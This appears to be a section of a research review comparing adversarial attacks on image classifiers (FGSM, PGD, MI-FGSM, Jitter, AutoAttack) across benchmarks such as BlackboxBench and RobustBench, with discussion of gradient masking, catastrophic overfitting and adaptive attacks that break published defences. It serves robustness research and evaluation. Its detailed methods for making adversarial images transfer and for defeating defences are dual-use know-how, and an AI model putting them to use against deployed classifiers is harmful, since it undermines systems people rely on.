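### A CIFAR-10 leaderboard with PGD ahead

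In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 30 transfer attacks in one codebase and published the results on a leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, they generated adversarial images on each of four undefended surrogate models and tested them on nine models, eight undefended and one adversarially trained. They ran targeted and untargeted attacks, each under both the L∞ and Euclidean norms. The leaderboard includes I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, but not FGSM or Jitter.

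The averages below come from the untargeted results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard. Each one covers the seven undefended models other than the surrogate. Ranges show the results for the two norms.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 59–61% | 61–67% | 65–67% |
| Inception v3 | 48% | 49–55% | 58–59% |
| ResNet-50 | 68–70% | 70–76% | 78–79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66–67% | 69–73% | 76–77% |

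PGD beat I-FGSM in all 56 comparisons (four surrogates, seven targets each, two norms) and MI-FGSM in 53. Under a single norm, its average lead over MI-FGSM ranged from 0.4 points on VGG19 to 10 points on Inception v3. The leaderboard's mean for each attack includes the surrogate itself and the adversarially trained model, so it mixes white-box success with transfer.

The order is the same for targeted attacks, but the success rates are much lower. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average rates are 35–37% for PGD, 26–28% for MI-FGSM and 19–22% for I-FGSM.

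Against the adversarially trained model, every attack has a success rate of about 33% in one set of results and 4% in the other. Zheng and colleagues tested all 10,000 images, including those a model gets wrong without any attack. If this model misclassifies about 32% of clean images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it will return a randomly chosen target label 3.6% of the time. So the set with the 4% rate almost certainly comes from the targeted attacks, and both rates probably consist almost entirely of errors that no attack caused.

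The success rate on other models depends more on the target model than on which of these three attacks is used. PGD images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNeXt-29, a close relative, about 94% of the time, but fooled PyramidNet272 only about 41% of the time. Swapping the surrogate and target models also changes the rate. PGD images made on VGG19 fooled DenseNet-121 about 75% of the time, while those made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG19 about 59% of the time.

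Two studies with different pairs of models can therefore report very different transfer rates for the same attack. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families on ImageNet. Images transferred fairly well within each family, but across families, similarity of design predicted transfer poorly. Images transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, even though the two process images differently.

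Zheng and colleagues' alternative predictor, Adversarial Divergence, fits a generative model to the perturbations that tend to fool each of two classifiers, then measures how much the two distributions differ. Pairs with low divergence had high transfer rates. The measure is useful for choosing surrogates, but as an explanation of transfer it is close to circular, because two models vulnerable to the same perturbations will share adversarial examples.

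### Why does the order change?

The random choice of test images and the perturbation budget are both unlikely reasons. Zheng and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the attacks kept their relative positions. Most attacks also gained transfer at a similar rate as the budget grew, which leaves their order unchanged.

PGD leads as clearly in the targeted results as in the untargeted ones. In the untargeted tests, I-FGSM may already transfer so well that momentum has little room to improve on it, but the targeted success rates are far too low for such a ceiling effect.

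The random start is a better candidate for explaining PGD's lead over I-FGSM, which is between 3.5 and 14 points on individual untargeted pairs. The codebase gives all attacks a common pipeline and changes only the part that defines each method. It treats PGD as I-FGSM with a change to the input, so the lead should come from the randomness in that change. I-FGSM already fooled each surrogate on at least 99.8% of images, so failures on the surrogates don't explain the gap.

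But in Lin and colleagues' ImageNet test, PGD transferred slightly worse than I-FGSM. The number of steps might explain why the two results differ. PGD starts each pixel at a random value within the budget, so ten steps of ε/10 leave many pixels short of the budget's edge. With more steps of the same size, they can reach it.

BlackboxBench's PGD might also add noise at every step, whereas standard PGD adds it only at the start. BlackboxBench groups PGD with attacks that transform the input, and its pipeline applies such transformations at every step. If the code handles PGD's noise the same way, each gradient comes from a different random point near the current image. This would resemble VMI-FGSM's sampling but take less computation, and it would make a large, consistent lead over I-FGSM less surprising. A test could compare runs with noise only at the start to runs with noise at every step.

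### More steps can hurt momentum

MI-FGSM compares worse when every attack runs for more steps. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of steps on ImageNet, keeping the perturbation budget and step size fixed. Most attacks transferred best at about 50 steps and then levelled off. MI-FGSM and its relatives NI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM transferred best at ten steps and got worse after that.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found much the same with separate code in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*. They evaluated 23 attacks, at a budget of 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their undefended models classified correctly when clean. The three momentum attacks converged within ten steps, and further steps did not improve the transfer rate and sometimes reduced it. They recommend stopping such attacks early.

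Momentum can delay an attack's response when the gradient changes sign. Suppose μ = 1 and each step moves a pixel value by 0.1ε. The gradient is positive for ten steps, then negative, always with the same size after normalisation. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both reach +ε at step 10. I-FGSM then reverses at once and reaches −ε at step 30. MI-FGSM needs ten negative steps to cancel its accumulated gradient, so the value doesn't move back until step 21 and reaches −ε at step 40.

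During that delay, MI-FGSM keeps pushing the perturbation against the limit of its budget in a direction the gradient no longer points. Zheng and colleagues call this "overaccumulation". As evidence, they report that changing the step size brought 50-step MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM close to or above their ten-step results. Resetting the accumulated gradient to zero every few steps had the same effect on CWA, another momentum attack on several surrogates.

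These remedies show that using more gradients doesn't in itself hurt transfer. Under MI-FGSM's original ε/T rule, the steps in a 50-step run would be a fifth as large as those in a ten-step run. A benchmark that keeps the larger step lets every pixel value travel five times as far, and this extra distance may be what hurts transfer.

Running more steps is the simplest single explanation for the reversal on CIFAR-10, because it would help PGD by removing the disadvantage of its random start and hurt MI-FGSM by letting old gradients accumulate. This explanation depends on how far beyond ten steps MI-FGSM ran there. A direct test would run I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on the same CIFAR-10 networks at ten and 50 steps, with both a fixed step size and one that is smaller for longer runs.

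*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) tests momentum more cleanly. In its transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both took ten steps of 0.15ε, and MI-FGSM used μ = 1. With those steps, a pixel value can reverse once and still reach the edge of the budget, so any advantage for MI-FGSM is less likely to come merely from making larger changes. However, the benchmark doesn't list PGD with a random start among its attacks, so it can't settle whether PGD or MI-FGSM transfers better.

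The same benchmark searched for the smallest budget at which each attack worked on each image, and plotted success over a range of budgets. For FGSM, it tried several budgets before narrowing the search, which is sensible because a single step can succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one, as the two-pixel loss showed.

### Image size and differences in code

Image size could also change how the attacks rank, since ImageNet networks usually take images of 224×224 or 299×299 pixels and CIFAR-10 networks take 32×32. The effect of size is hard to isolate because the networks and classes also differ between the two datasets.

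Results for TI-FGSM, which makes a perturbation less sensitive to shifts of the image, suggest that the dataset can affect how well an attack transfers. TI-FGSM often came second in Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet comparison of five attacks that modify the input. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, its average was within half a point of I-FGSM's for every surrogate and setting. A shift of a few pixels barely changes a 299-pixel image but can move an object noticeably in a 32-pixel one, which may explain why the method loses its advantage on small images. Momentum has no such obvious link to image size.

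Differences in code can matter just as much. NI-FGSM adds a look-ahead to MI-FGSM, and Zhao and colleagues found that it transferred better than MI-FGSM, at least for short runs. But on the BlackboxBench leaderboard, their mean success rates differ by at most 0.1 points in all 16 combinations of surrogate and setting.

The likely reason is the normalisation problem described earlier, which can make the look-ahead so small that NI-FGSM is almost identical to MI-FGSM. By contrast, PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along only the latest gradient, averaged 82–85% in the same benchmark with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and beat PGD for every surrogate under both norms. The leaderboard is therefore evidence against only the plain version of momentum in these runs, not against momentum in general.

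### Adversarially trained targets

I-FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all had untargeted success rates between 32% and 34% against the leaderboard's adversarially trained model. The attacks used undefended surrogate models to make their images, which seem to have had almost no effect on the target.

An adversarially trained surrogate works better on CIFAR-100. In *F2AT*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) computed images on an adversarially trained VGG-16 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them on models from five kinds of adversarial training. Four were SAT, the standard method based on PGD, and the variants TRADES, MART and SEAT. The fifth was their own method, F2AT, which separates the high-order bits of each pixel value from the low-order bits, where most of a small perturbation sits, and trains the model to rely more on the high-order bits.

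These are the accuracies of their ResNet-18 models. The last column gives the result of a white-box PGD attack for comparison.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM, transferred | PGD-20, transferred | MI-FGSM, transferred | PGD-20, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SAT | 51.83% | 37.40% | 37.15% | 37.02% | 22.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 53.46% | 40.07% | 39.82% | 39.08% | 25.98% |
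| CIFAR-100 | MART | 51.35% | 38.53% | 38.39% | 38.02% | 26.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | SEAT | 53.74% | 38.80% | 38.39% | 38.22% | 26.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | F2AT | 54.19% | 40.20% | 39.99% | 39.66% | 26.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SAT | 31.52% | 30.77% | 30.78% | 30.75% | 12.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 36.19% | 35.78% | 35.81% | 35.78% | 11.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MART | 33.57% | 33.33% | 33.39% | 33.35% | 13.93% |
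| Tiny ImageNet | SEAT | 35.51% | 35.45% | 35.51% | 35.44% | 15.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet | F2AT | 40.54% | 40.55% | 40.64% | 40.43% | 16.30% |

The clean and white-box figures are averages over several training runs, while the transfer figures come from the best model of each kind. Small differences between the two sets of figures therefore mean little.

On CIFAR-100, transferred images lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points, roughly half as much as white-box PGD. The results for FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM usually differed by about half a point, and by one point on the TRADES model. On a larger network, WRN-34-10, they never differed by more than half a point.

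PGD loses almost all of its advantage over FGSM when the images are transferred to other models. In white-box attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, 20-step PGD lowered accuracy by about ten points more than FGSM did. On Qian and colleagues' SAT model for CIFAR-10, transferred images lowered accuracy by 15.9 points with FGSM and 16.4 with PGD.

So PGD's other 19 gradients mostly seem to fit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The first gradient contains most of what the two models have in common. This also explains why MI-FGSM has little room to improve. Even without momentum, PGD transfers slightly better than FGSM here in most cases.

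The remaining differences between PGD and MI-FGSM are small but consistent. In all 15 comparisons, across both networks on CIFAR-100 and the single network on Tiny ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger in the white-box setting and MI-FGSM was slightly stronger when the images came from the surrogate. MI-FGSM's transfer advantage on CIFAR-100 was between 0.1 and 0.7 points. The overfitting account predicts this pattern, since images fitted more closely to one model fool it more often but fool other models slightly less often.

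This result is also evidence that image size alone doesn't explain PGD's lead on CIFAR-10, because MI-FGSM came out ahead on CIFAR-100, whose images are just as small. The comparison is imperfect because Qian and colleagues' surrogate was adversarially trained and the leaderboard's surrogates weren't.

The Tiny ImageNet results need more caution. Transferred images lowered accuracy by less than one point on every model, and not at all on some, even though the white-box attacks worked well. The target models' resistance can't fully explain this, because models with the same kinds of training lost 13 to 16 points on CIFAR-100.

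The surrogate is a more likely cause. If the VGG-16 had learned Tiny ImageNet badly, its gradients would be a poor guide to the features other models use, and perturbations based on them would affect those models much like random noise. An error in the test code could produce the same result. Either way, all the attacks failed, and differences of a few hundredths of a point are too small to rank them. The results also don't show that attacks made with a well-trained surrogate would fail on Tiny ImageNet.

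The surrogate's training therefore matters far more than the attack when the target is adversarially trained. Zheng and colleagues also found that images transfer better between models with the same training strategy, which they link to the image frequencies such models rely on.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their attacks against nine defences of three types: adversarial training, simple input processing, and networks meant to remove the perturbation. The best attack against one defence was not necessarily the best against another. DiffPure, which cleans images before classification, is claimed to be highly robust to white-box attacks, but it was vulnerable to transferred images whose perturbations could survive the cleaning.

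### Would Jitter's images transfer?

The BlackboxBench leaderboard doesn't include Jitter, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested it. The 2020 benchmark came out before Jitter existed, and Schwinn and colleagues measured only white-box success. The arguments below are therefore predictions.

Jitter's noise is the best reason to expect its images to transfer well. The noise keeps changing how much each wrong class counts, so the attack is less likely to follow one narrow path on the surrogate. Many successful transfer attacks also vary something during the run, such as the image size or the surrogate's weights.

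But Jitter's noise is poorly suited to improving transfer. It changes how the attack combines the gradients of different classes, while those gradients all still come from the same network at the same image. If the network relies on some peculiar texture to recognise cats, every noisy version of the loss will still depend on that texture. Resizing the image or changing the network's weights can weaken that dependence, probably much more than reweighting the classes can.

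Jitter's wider choice of wrong labels could also help or hurt transfer. It might find an easy wrong class that an attack using cross-entropy would miss. But models probably share common confusions, such as cats with dogs, more often than rare ones, so an image that exploits a rare confusion on the surrogate may not fool the target.

The last part of Jitter's loss is a more serious problem. After an image fools the surrogate, the attack starts to shrink the perturbation, which leaves the image just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary. The target's boundary is in a different place, so the image may not cross it.

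Take a fixed direction from the clean image. Let d_S be the distance to the surrogate's boundary and d_T the distance to the target's. If the finished image lies at k times d_S, it fools the target when

$$d_T < k\,d_S$$

Schwinn and colleagues found that, on average, the decision boundary was crossed 87% of the way to the adversarial image for Jitter and 48% for DLR, which gives k of about 1.15 and 2.1. If a target's boundary were 30% farther away than the surrogate's, the DLR image would still fool it but the Jitter image would not. Real boundaries aren't this simple, and the two attacks don't move in the same direction, but an attacker who doesn't know where the target's boundary is should normally use the whole perturbation budget.

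Results for other attacks support this. Zheng and colleagues found that transfer rates rose with the perturbation budget for every transfer attack they tested. Using several measures of visibility besides the L∞ norm, Zhao and colleagues found that all 23 transfer attacks they tested made more noticeable changes than ordinary PGD at the same budget. Better transfer seems to go with more visible changes, whereas Jitter was designed to make smaller ones.

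The published version of Jitter will probably transfer worse than PGD with cross-entropy at the same budget. Removing the division by perturbation size should help considerably. That leaves a loss on rescaled logits with noise, which an attacker could combine with MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient or with random resizing. There is much less reason to expect that version to transfer poorly.

The Torchattacks version may also behave differently from the published one because its default settings shrink the perturbation less. A useful test would compare both versions, with and without the division, against cross-entropy under the same PGD rule, on images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

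### How far ahead are the strongest transfer attacks?

Plain I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD are all well below the top of the BlackboxBench leaderboard. These are average untargeted rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, over the same seven undefended targets and two norms as before:

| Attack | What it adds | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | – | 68–70% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 70–76% |
| PGD | Randomness | 78–79% |
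| DI²-FGSM | Random resizing and padding | 83–85% |
| MI-DI | Momentum with random resizing and padding | 85–87% |
| MI-DI-TI-SI | The same, with shifts and rescaled pixel values | 89–90% |
| SWA | One surrogate with averaged weights | 97% |
| LGV | Many versions of the surrogate | 97–98% |
| Bayesian attack | A distribution over surrogates | 97–98% |

Momentum still helps when added to random resizing, raising the average by half a point to four points, depending on the norm. But resizing alone improved I-FGSM more than momentum did. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet results, where the same resizing method beat newer ways of changing the input when every attack used the same number of input copies.

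The top three attacks improve the surrogate before the attack begins. LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) continues training the network with a high, constant learning rate, saves its weights along the way, and then runs an iterative attack on the saved versions. SWA (Stochastic Weight Averaging) also trains with a high learning rate, but averages the weights into one network and attacks that. The Bayesian attack estimates a probability distribution over possible weights from a single training run, and can in principle sample an unlimited number of slightly different networks from it.

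These methods work partly because of variety, which also helps when an attacker combines several separate surrogates. Even simple random changes to the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the transfer rate to 84–85%.

But SWA reaches 97% with a single network, so an attacker doesn't need many versions at the time of the attack. Zheng and colleagues' description of LGV suggests that a high learning rate also helps by leading to wider regions of weights that work well. Networks from those regions generalise better and yield adversarial examples that small changes are less likely to spoil. SWA's result suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing a better region.

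The extra training takes a lot of computation, but an attacker needs to do it only once per surrogate and can then attack any number of images. I-FGSM uses the same number of gradients per image on the averaged network as on the original.

The Bayesian attack improves transfer even more with other surrogates. With Inception v3, its success rate averaged 95–96%, compared with 58–59% for PGD. It also raised the success rate on PyramidNet272, the hardest undefended target for images made with ResNet-50, from about 41% to 86–91%.

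Zhao and colleagues left CIFAR out of their study because they considered transfer on small datasets "well solved". These results support that view for undefended models. But the Bayesian attack's success rate on the leaderboard's adversarially trained model never exceeded 35% and was only a point or two above plain I-FGSM's.

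## Is any of the four enough to show that a defence works?

None of the four is enough. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and the score is the same in both cases. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore only an upper limit on a model's true robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a defence, while the defence's inventors have to show that no attack can work.

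A defence may withstand all four attacks and still not work. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM normally follow the gradient of the same loss, so a model on which that gradient is useless can defeat all three. Jitter's rescaling deals with extreme logits, but the attack still depends on gradients from the network.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

A model masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't lead to them. Training can cause this by accident, as it did with the logit penalties that Mosbach and colleagues studied. When masking follows from the design of the defence, Athalye and colleagues speak of "obfuscated gradients", and they found a way round each form:

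| Form | What goes wrong | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Part of the computation has no derivative, or a misleading one | Run the real defence forwards, but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient (BPDA, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation) |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence uses random numbers, so each gradient reflects only one draw | Average the gradient over many draws (EOT, Expectation over Transformation) |
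| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence runs a long loop, such as repeated cleaning of the image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | Rewrite the search in other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop |

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, is an example of gradient shattering. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, both 0.66 and 0.67 become 1111110000. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger change in the colour value would flip a digit.

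The inventors wrote their own attack for the encoded images, and it reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. A version that also used adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under the inventors' attack but only 30% under the new one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47% in Athalye and colleagues' tests. The encoded model had trained against a weak attack, which did little to protect it from a stronger one.

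Of nine defences that the ICLR conference accepted in 2018, seven, including thermometer encoding, relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The remaining two of the nine used adversarial training.

### Warning signs

You can often detect gradient masking without a new attack by comparing results whose order you know in advance. For example, PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM, because it has the same perturbation budget and computes more gradients. If it succeeds less often, it has probably got stuck.

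Likewise, transferred images shouldn't beat white-box ones, because an attacker who has the model's gradients can also compute images on a surrogate. The inventors' results already contained evidence of masking. Transferred images cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%.

With an unlimited budget, any attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. A budget of 128/255, about half the pixel range, is nearly enough, because it lets the attacker turn every image into the same middle grey. The classifier then has to give them all the same label, which is right for only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

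*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine-learning systems for voting, applied this test to ResNet-20 classifiers. On one of them, MI-FGSM still left 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. On another, FGSM cut accuracy to 0% but PGD, MI-FGSM and APGD didn't, which is two warning signs. All three iterative attacks used cross-entropy loss, so the second and third added no independent evidence.

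Athalye and colleagues list two related signs. An attack's success rate should rise as the budget grows, because a larger box contains every image in a smaller one. And random sampling, even of 100,000 points in the box, shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

These signs show that an attack has failed, but the model isn't always the cause. An attack that takes ten steps of 2/255 can change each pixel by at most 20/255, so it would fail the unlimited-budget test on many models with usable gradients. On the distilled CIFAR-10 networks, ten-step Jitter did worse than FGSM while PGD fooled nearly every image, so those networks' gradients were evidently usable. It makes sense to check the step size and the number of steps before attributing the failure to the defence.

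*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) applies these checks to an ImageNet model trained with a penalty on the size of its loss gradients. The penalty might have hidden adversarial examples instead of removing them. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 63.59% on transferred images, 54% under white-box PGD with 100 steps, and 51.58% under a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as expected, which makes severe masking unlikely, though an attack that nobody has tried could still succeed.

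Software can automate some of this. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test that detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest case of a defence that withstands one of the four attacks but fails against another comes from using FGSM for training. FGSM is attractive for this because it needs less computation than PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. By the same count, FGSM training needs four.

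Training on FGSM images often works for a while, but then robustness to PGD collapses, sometimes within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. This is called catastrophic overfitting. The two-pixel loss used earlier for FGSM and PGD shows how a model can resist FGSM but not PGD. FGSM ends at the corner (1, 1), where the loss is −0.5, while the loss at (1, −1) is 2.5. Training on FGSM images uses only the first corner, so it does not directly lower the loss at the second.

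In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported such a collapse in a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet with FGSM and a random start. At epoch 57, the model had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. Tested with FGSM alone, it would have seemed about as robust as the gradient-penalty model above.

FGSM can rank models in the wrong order on CIFAR-100. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on FGSM images with random starts. The budget was presumably 16/255, as in the matching CIFAR-10 experiments.

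| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint before the collapse | 30.40% | 14.78% | 11.74% | 8.82% |
| Final model, after the collapse | 39.40% | 47.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Final model, trained with a penalty that prevented the collapse | 48.70% | 22.58% | 16.57% | 10.82% |

Under FGSM, the collapsed model looks twice as robust as the stable one. It also classifies more images correctly with FGSM's perturbation than without it.

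Zhao and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model return a particular label. In their account, FGSM's perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, and the network learns to read the label from that pattern. The penalty in the last row discourages perturbations that look alike within a class, and it prevented the collapse. That is better evidence for their explanation than a correlation, but it isn't proof, because several quite different changes to training also prevent the collapse.

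*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the network's weights. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between FGSM's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero, so the single step was no longer aligned with PGD's direction.

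Pan then changed the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to bring back the robust weights. In a more elaborate single-step method, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. Resetting the weights to the running average whenever PGD accuracy dropped prevented a lasting collapse in every run of that method.

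This is a better explanation of why training doesn't undo the damage than of how the damage starts. Pan's argument assumes that the weights drift without a preferred direction. Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training violates this assumption, and resetting the weights doesn't work there. Yet the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the attack lowers the loss on a few training images, as on the two-pixel loss, and that these images appear before the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated on fewer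 pixels. These findings could all describe one process, and the first is the most useful clue to how it begins.

A random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, although *SORA* (2026) lists it among the remedies. Both the Swin Transformer and the CIFAR-100 networks in the table used one.

A PGD test can also miss a collapsed model. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, but ten steps broke the model. MI-FGSM may need more steps than PGD to overcome the misleading first gradient, because it keeps that gradient in its running total. This is a prediction from the update rule, and ten-step runs on a collapsed model would test it.

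### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack so that researchers could run one fixed, strong test without tuning anything. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, run once without restarts.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T (targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
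- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each attack can succeed where another fails. The DLR loss still works when large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and targeting nine classes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses. FAB-T searches along different paths because it doesn't raise a loss within a fixed budget. Square Attack can succeed even where gradients are useless.

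An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues recommended this way of counting. Suppose two attacks each leave 50 of 100 images correctly classified, but the second succeeds on ten of the images on which the first fails. The combined robust accuracy is then 40%, lower than the 50% measured with either attack alone.

The full set of attacks takes a lot of computation. With 100 iterations per run, the three gradient attacks need roughly 1,900 iterations on an image where they all fail, and Square Attack adds 5,000 forward passes. The attacks run one after another and skip images on which an earlier attack has fooled the model, so weak models take far less computation to test. Nine target classes cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only a small share of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

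### What RobustBench accepts

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, set up. It has rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but none for Tiny ImageNet. A 2025 copy of its model list has 38 entries for CIFAR-100 at 8/255, including these:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
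|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with images from a diffusion model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| 2 | MeanSparse version of WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 42.25% |
| 3 | MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| 38 | PreActResNet-18 from 2020 | 53.83% | 18.95% |

The website also lists some models that are missing from this copy, and it may have added more since. Even so, the best CIFAR-100 model in the copy fails on more than half of the test images, while the best CIFAR-10 model keeps 73.71% accuracy. The ranking also doesn't account for clean accuracy. MixedNUTS is less than a point behind the leader, but the attack flips about half of its correct answers, compared with 43% of the leader's.

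RobustBench generally accepts a defence only if its gradients aren't zero, its predictions involve no randomness and it runs no optimisation loop. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. They restrict the leaderboard to models on which AutoAttack is likely to be accurate, so high accuracy under AutoAttack is much weaker evidence of robustness for a model that breaks the rules.

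### When AutoAttack is wrong

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, breaks the rule against randomness. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. It then combines them with CrossMax, which rescales the predictions and takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained this model with its inventor's code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. Each row of the table from the fourth onwards adds something to the attack in the row above it:

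| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The model would have been at the top of the CIFAR-100 list above with AutoAttack's 47.9%, but at the bottom with 13.8%. Percentages from a sample of 100 images are rough, but a 34-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

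Plain PGD beat AutoAttack here, probably because its 500 steps partly averaged out the randomness. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack's scores because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. That is reasonable for deterministic models, but a randomised defence can interfere with Square Attack too, since a change to the image may appear to help the attack only because the random numbers differed.

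The last three rows show results for an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after studying the defence. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques. They identified CrossMax as the obstacle, removed it from the model used to compute the images, and tested those images on the real defence.

They also checked the original evaluation with a unit test. They retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the altered model. The attack found an adversarial example only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real model were weak evidence that the defence worked.

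Adaptive attacks can also contain mistakes. The first version of this evaluation ran several stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, which produced perturbations up to ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

DASH, the combined attack with the 99.9% success rate, may have the same fault. The paper reports that AutoAttack fooled a 2023 CIFAR-100 model by Wang and colleagues on 78% of images at 7/255. RobustBench lists two models from that project, with error rates under attack of 57% and 61% at the larger budget of 8/255. The same attack can't be that much stronger with a smaller budget, so the DASH test probably used larger perturbations than the paper states, or a different model.

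Broken defences are common. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break all 13 defences they evaluated, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Each attack takes expert work, so *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them. One agent broke 75% of simplified, exercise-style defences but only 13% of those with real research code, and another model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Those figures date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

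### Should papers still report FGSM or PGD?

Neither FGSM nor PGD is enough as the main evidence for a new defence. FGSM can rank a collapsed model above a robust one. PGD with cross-entropy can fail almost completely on a model with unusual logits, such as the one by Pang and colleagues. Researchers who tune a defence until it resists a particular attack may also be unknowingly selecting for gradient masking.

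The case for using them is stronger when comparing undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly every undefended model to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Most of its conclusions were the same under both tests. But a smaller perturbation budget can solve the same problem without a weaker attack. For instance, the 2025 study that defended AutoAttack's scores reports them at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

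Reporting FGSM and PGD also makes results comparable with the many older papers that report only those attacks, provided that the budget and settings match. FGSM adds only one gradient computation per image, and its score is a useful check on PGD's, because a model that resists PGD better than FGSM needs a closer look.

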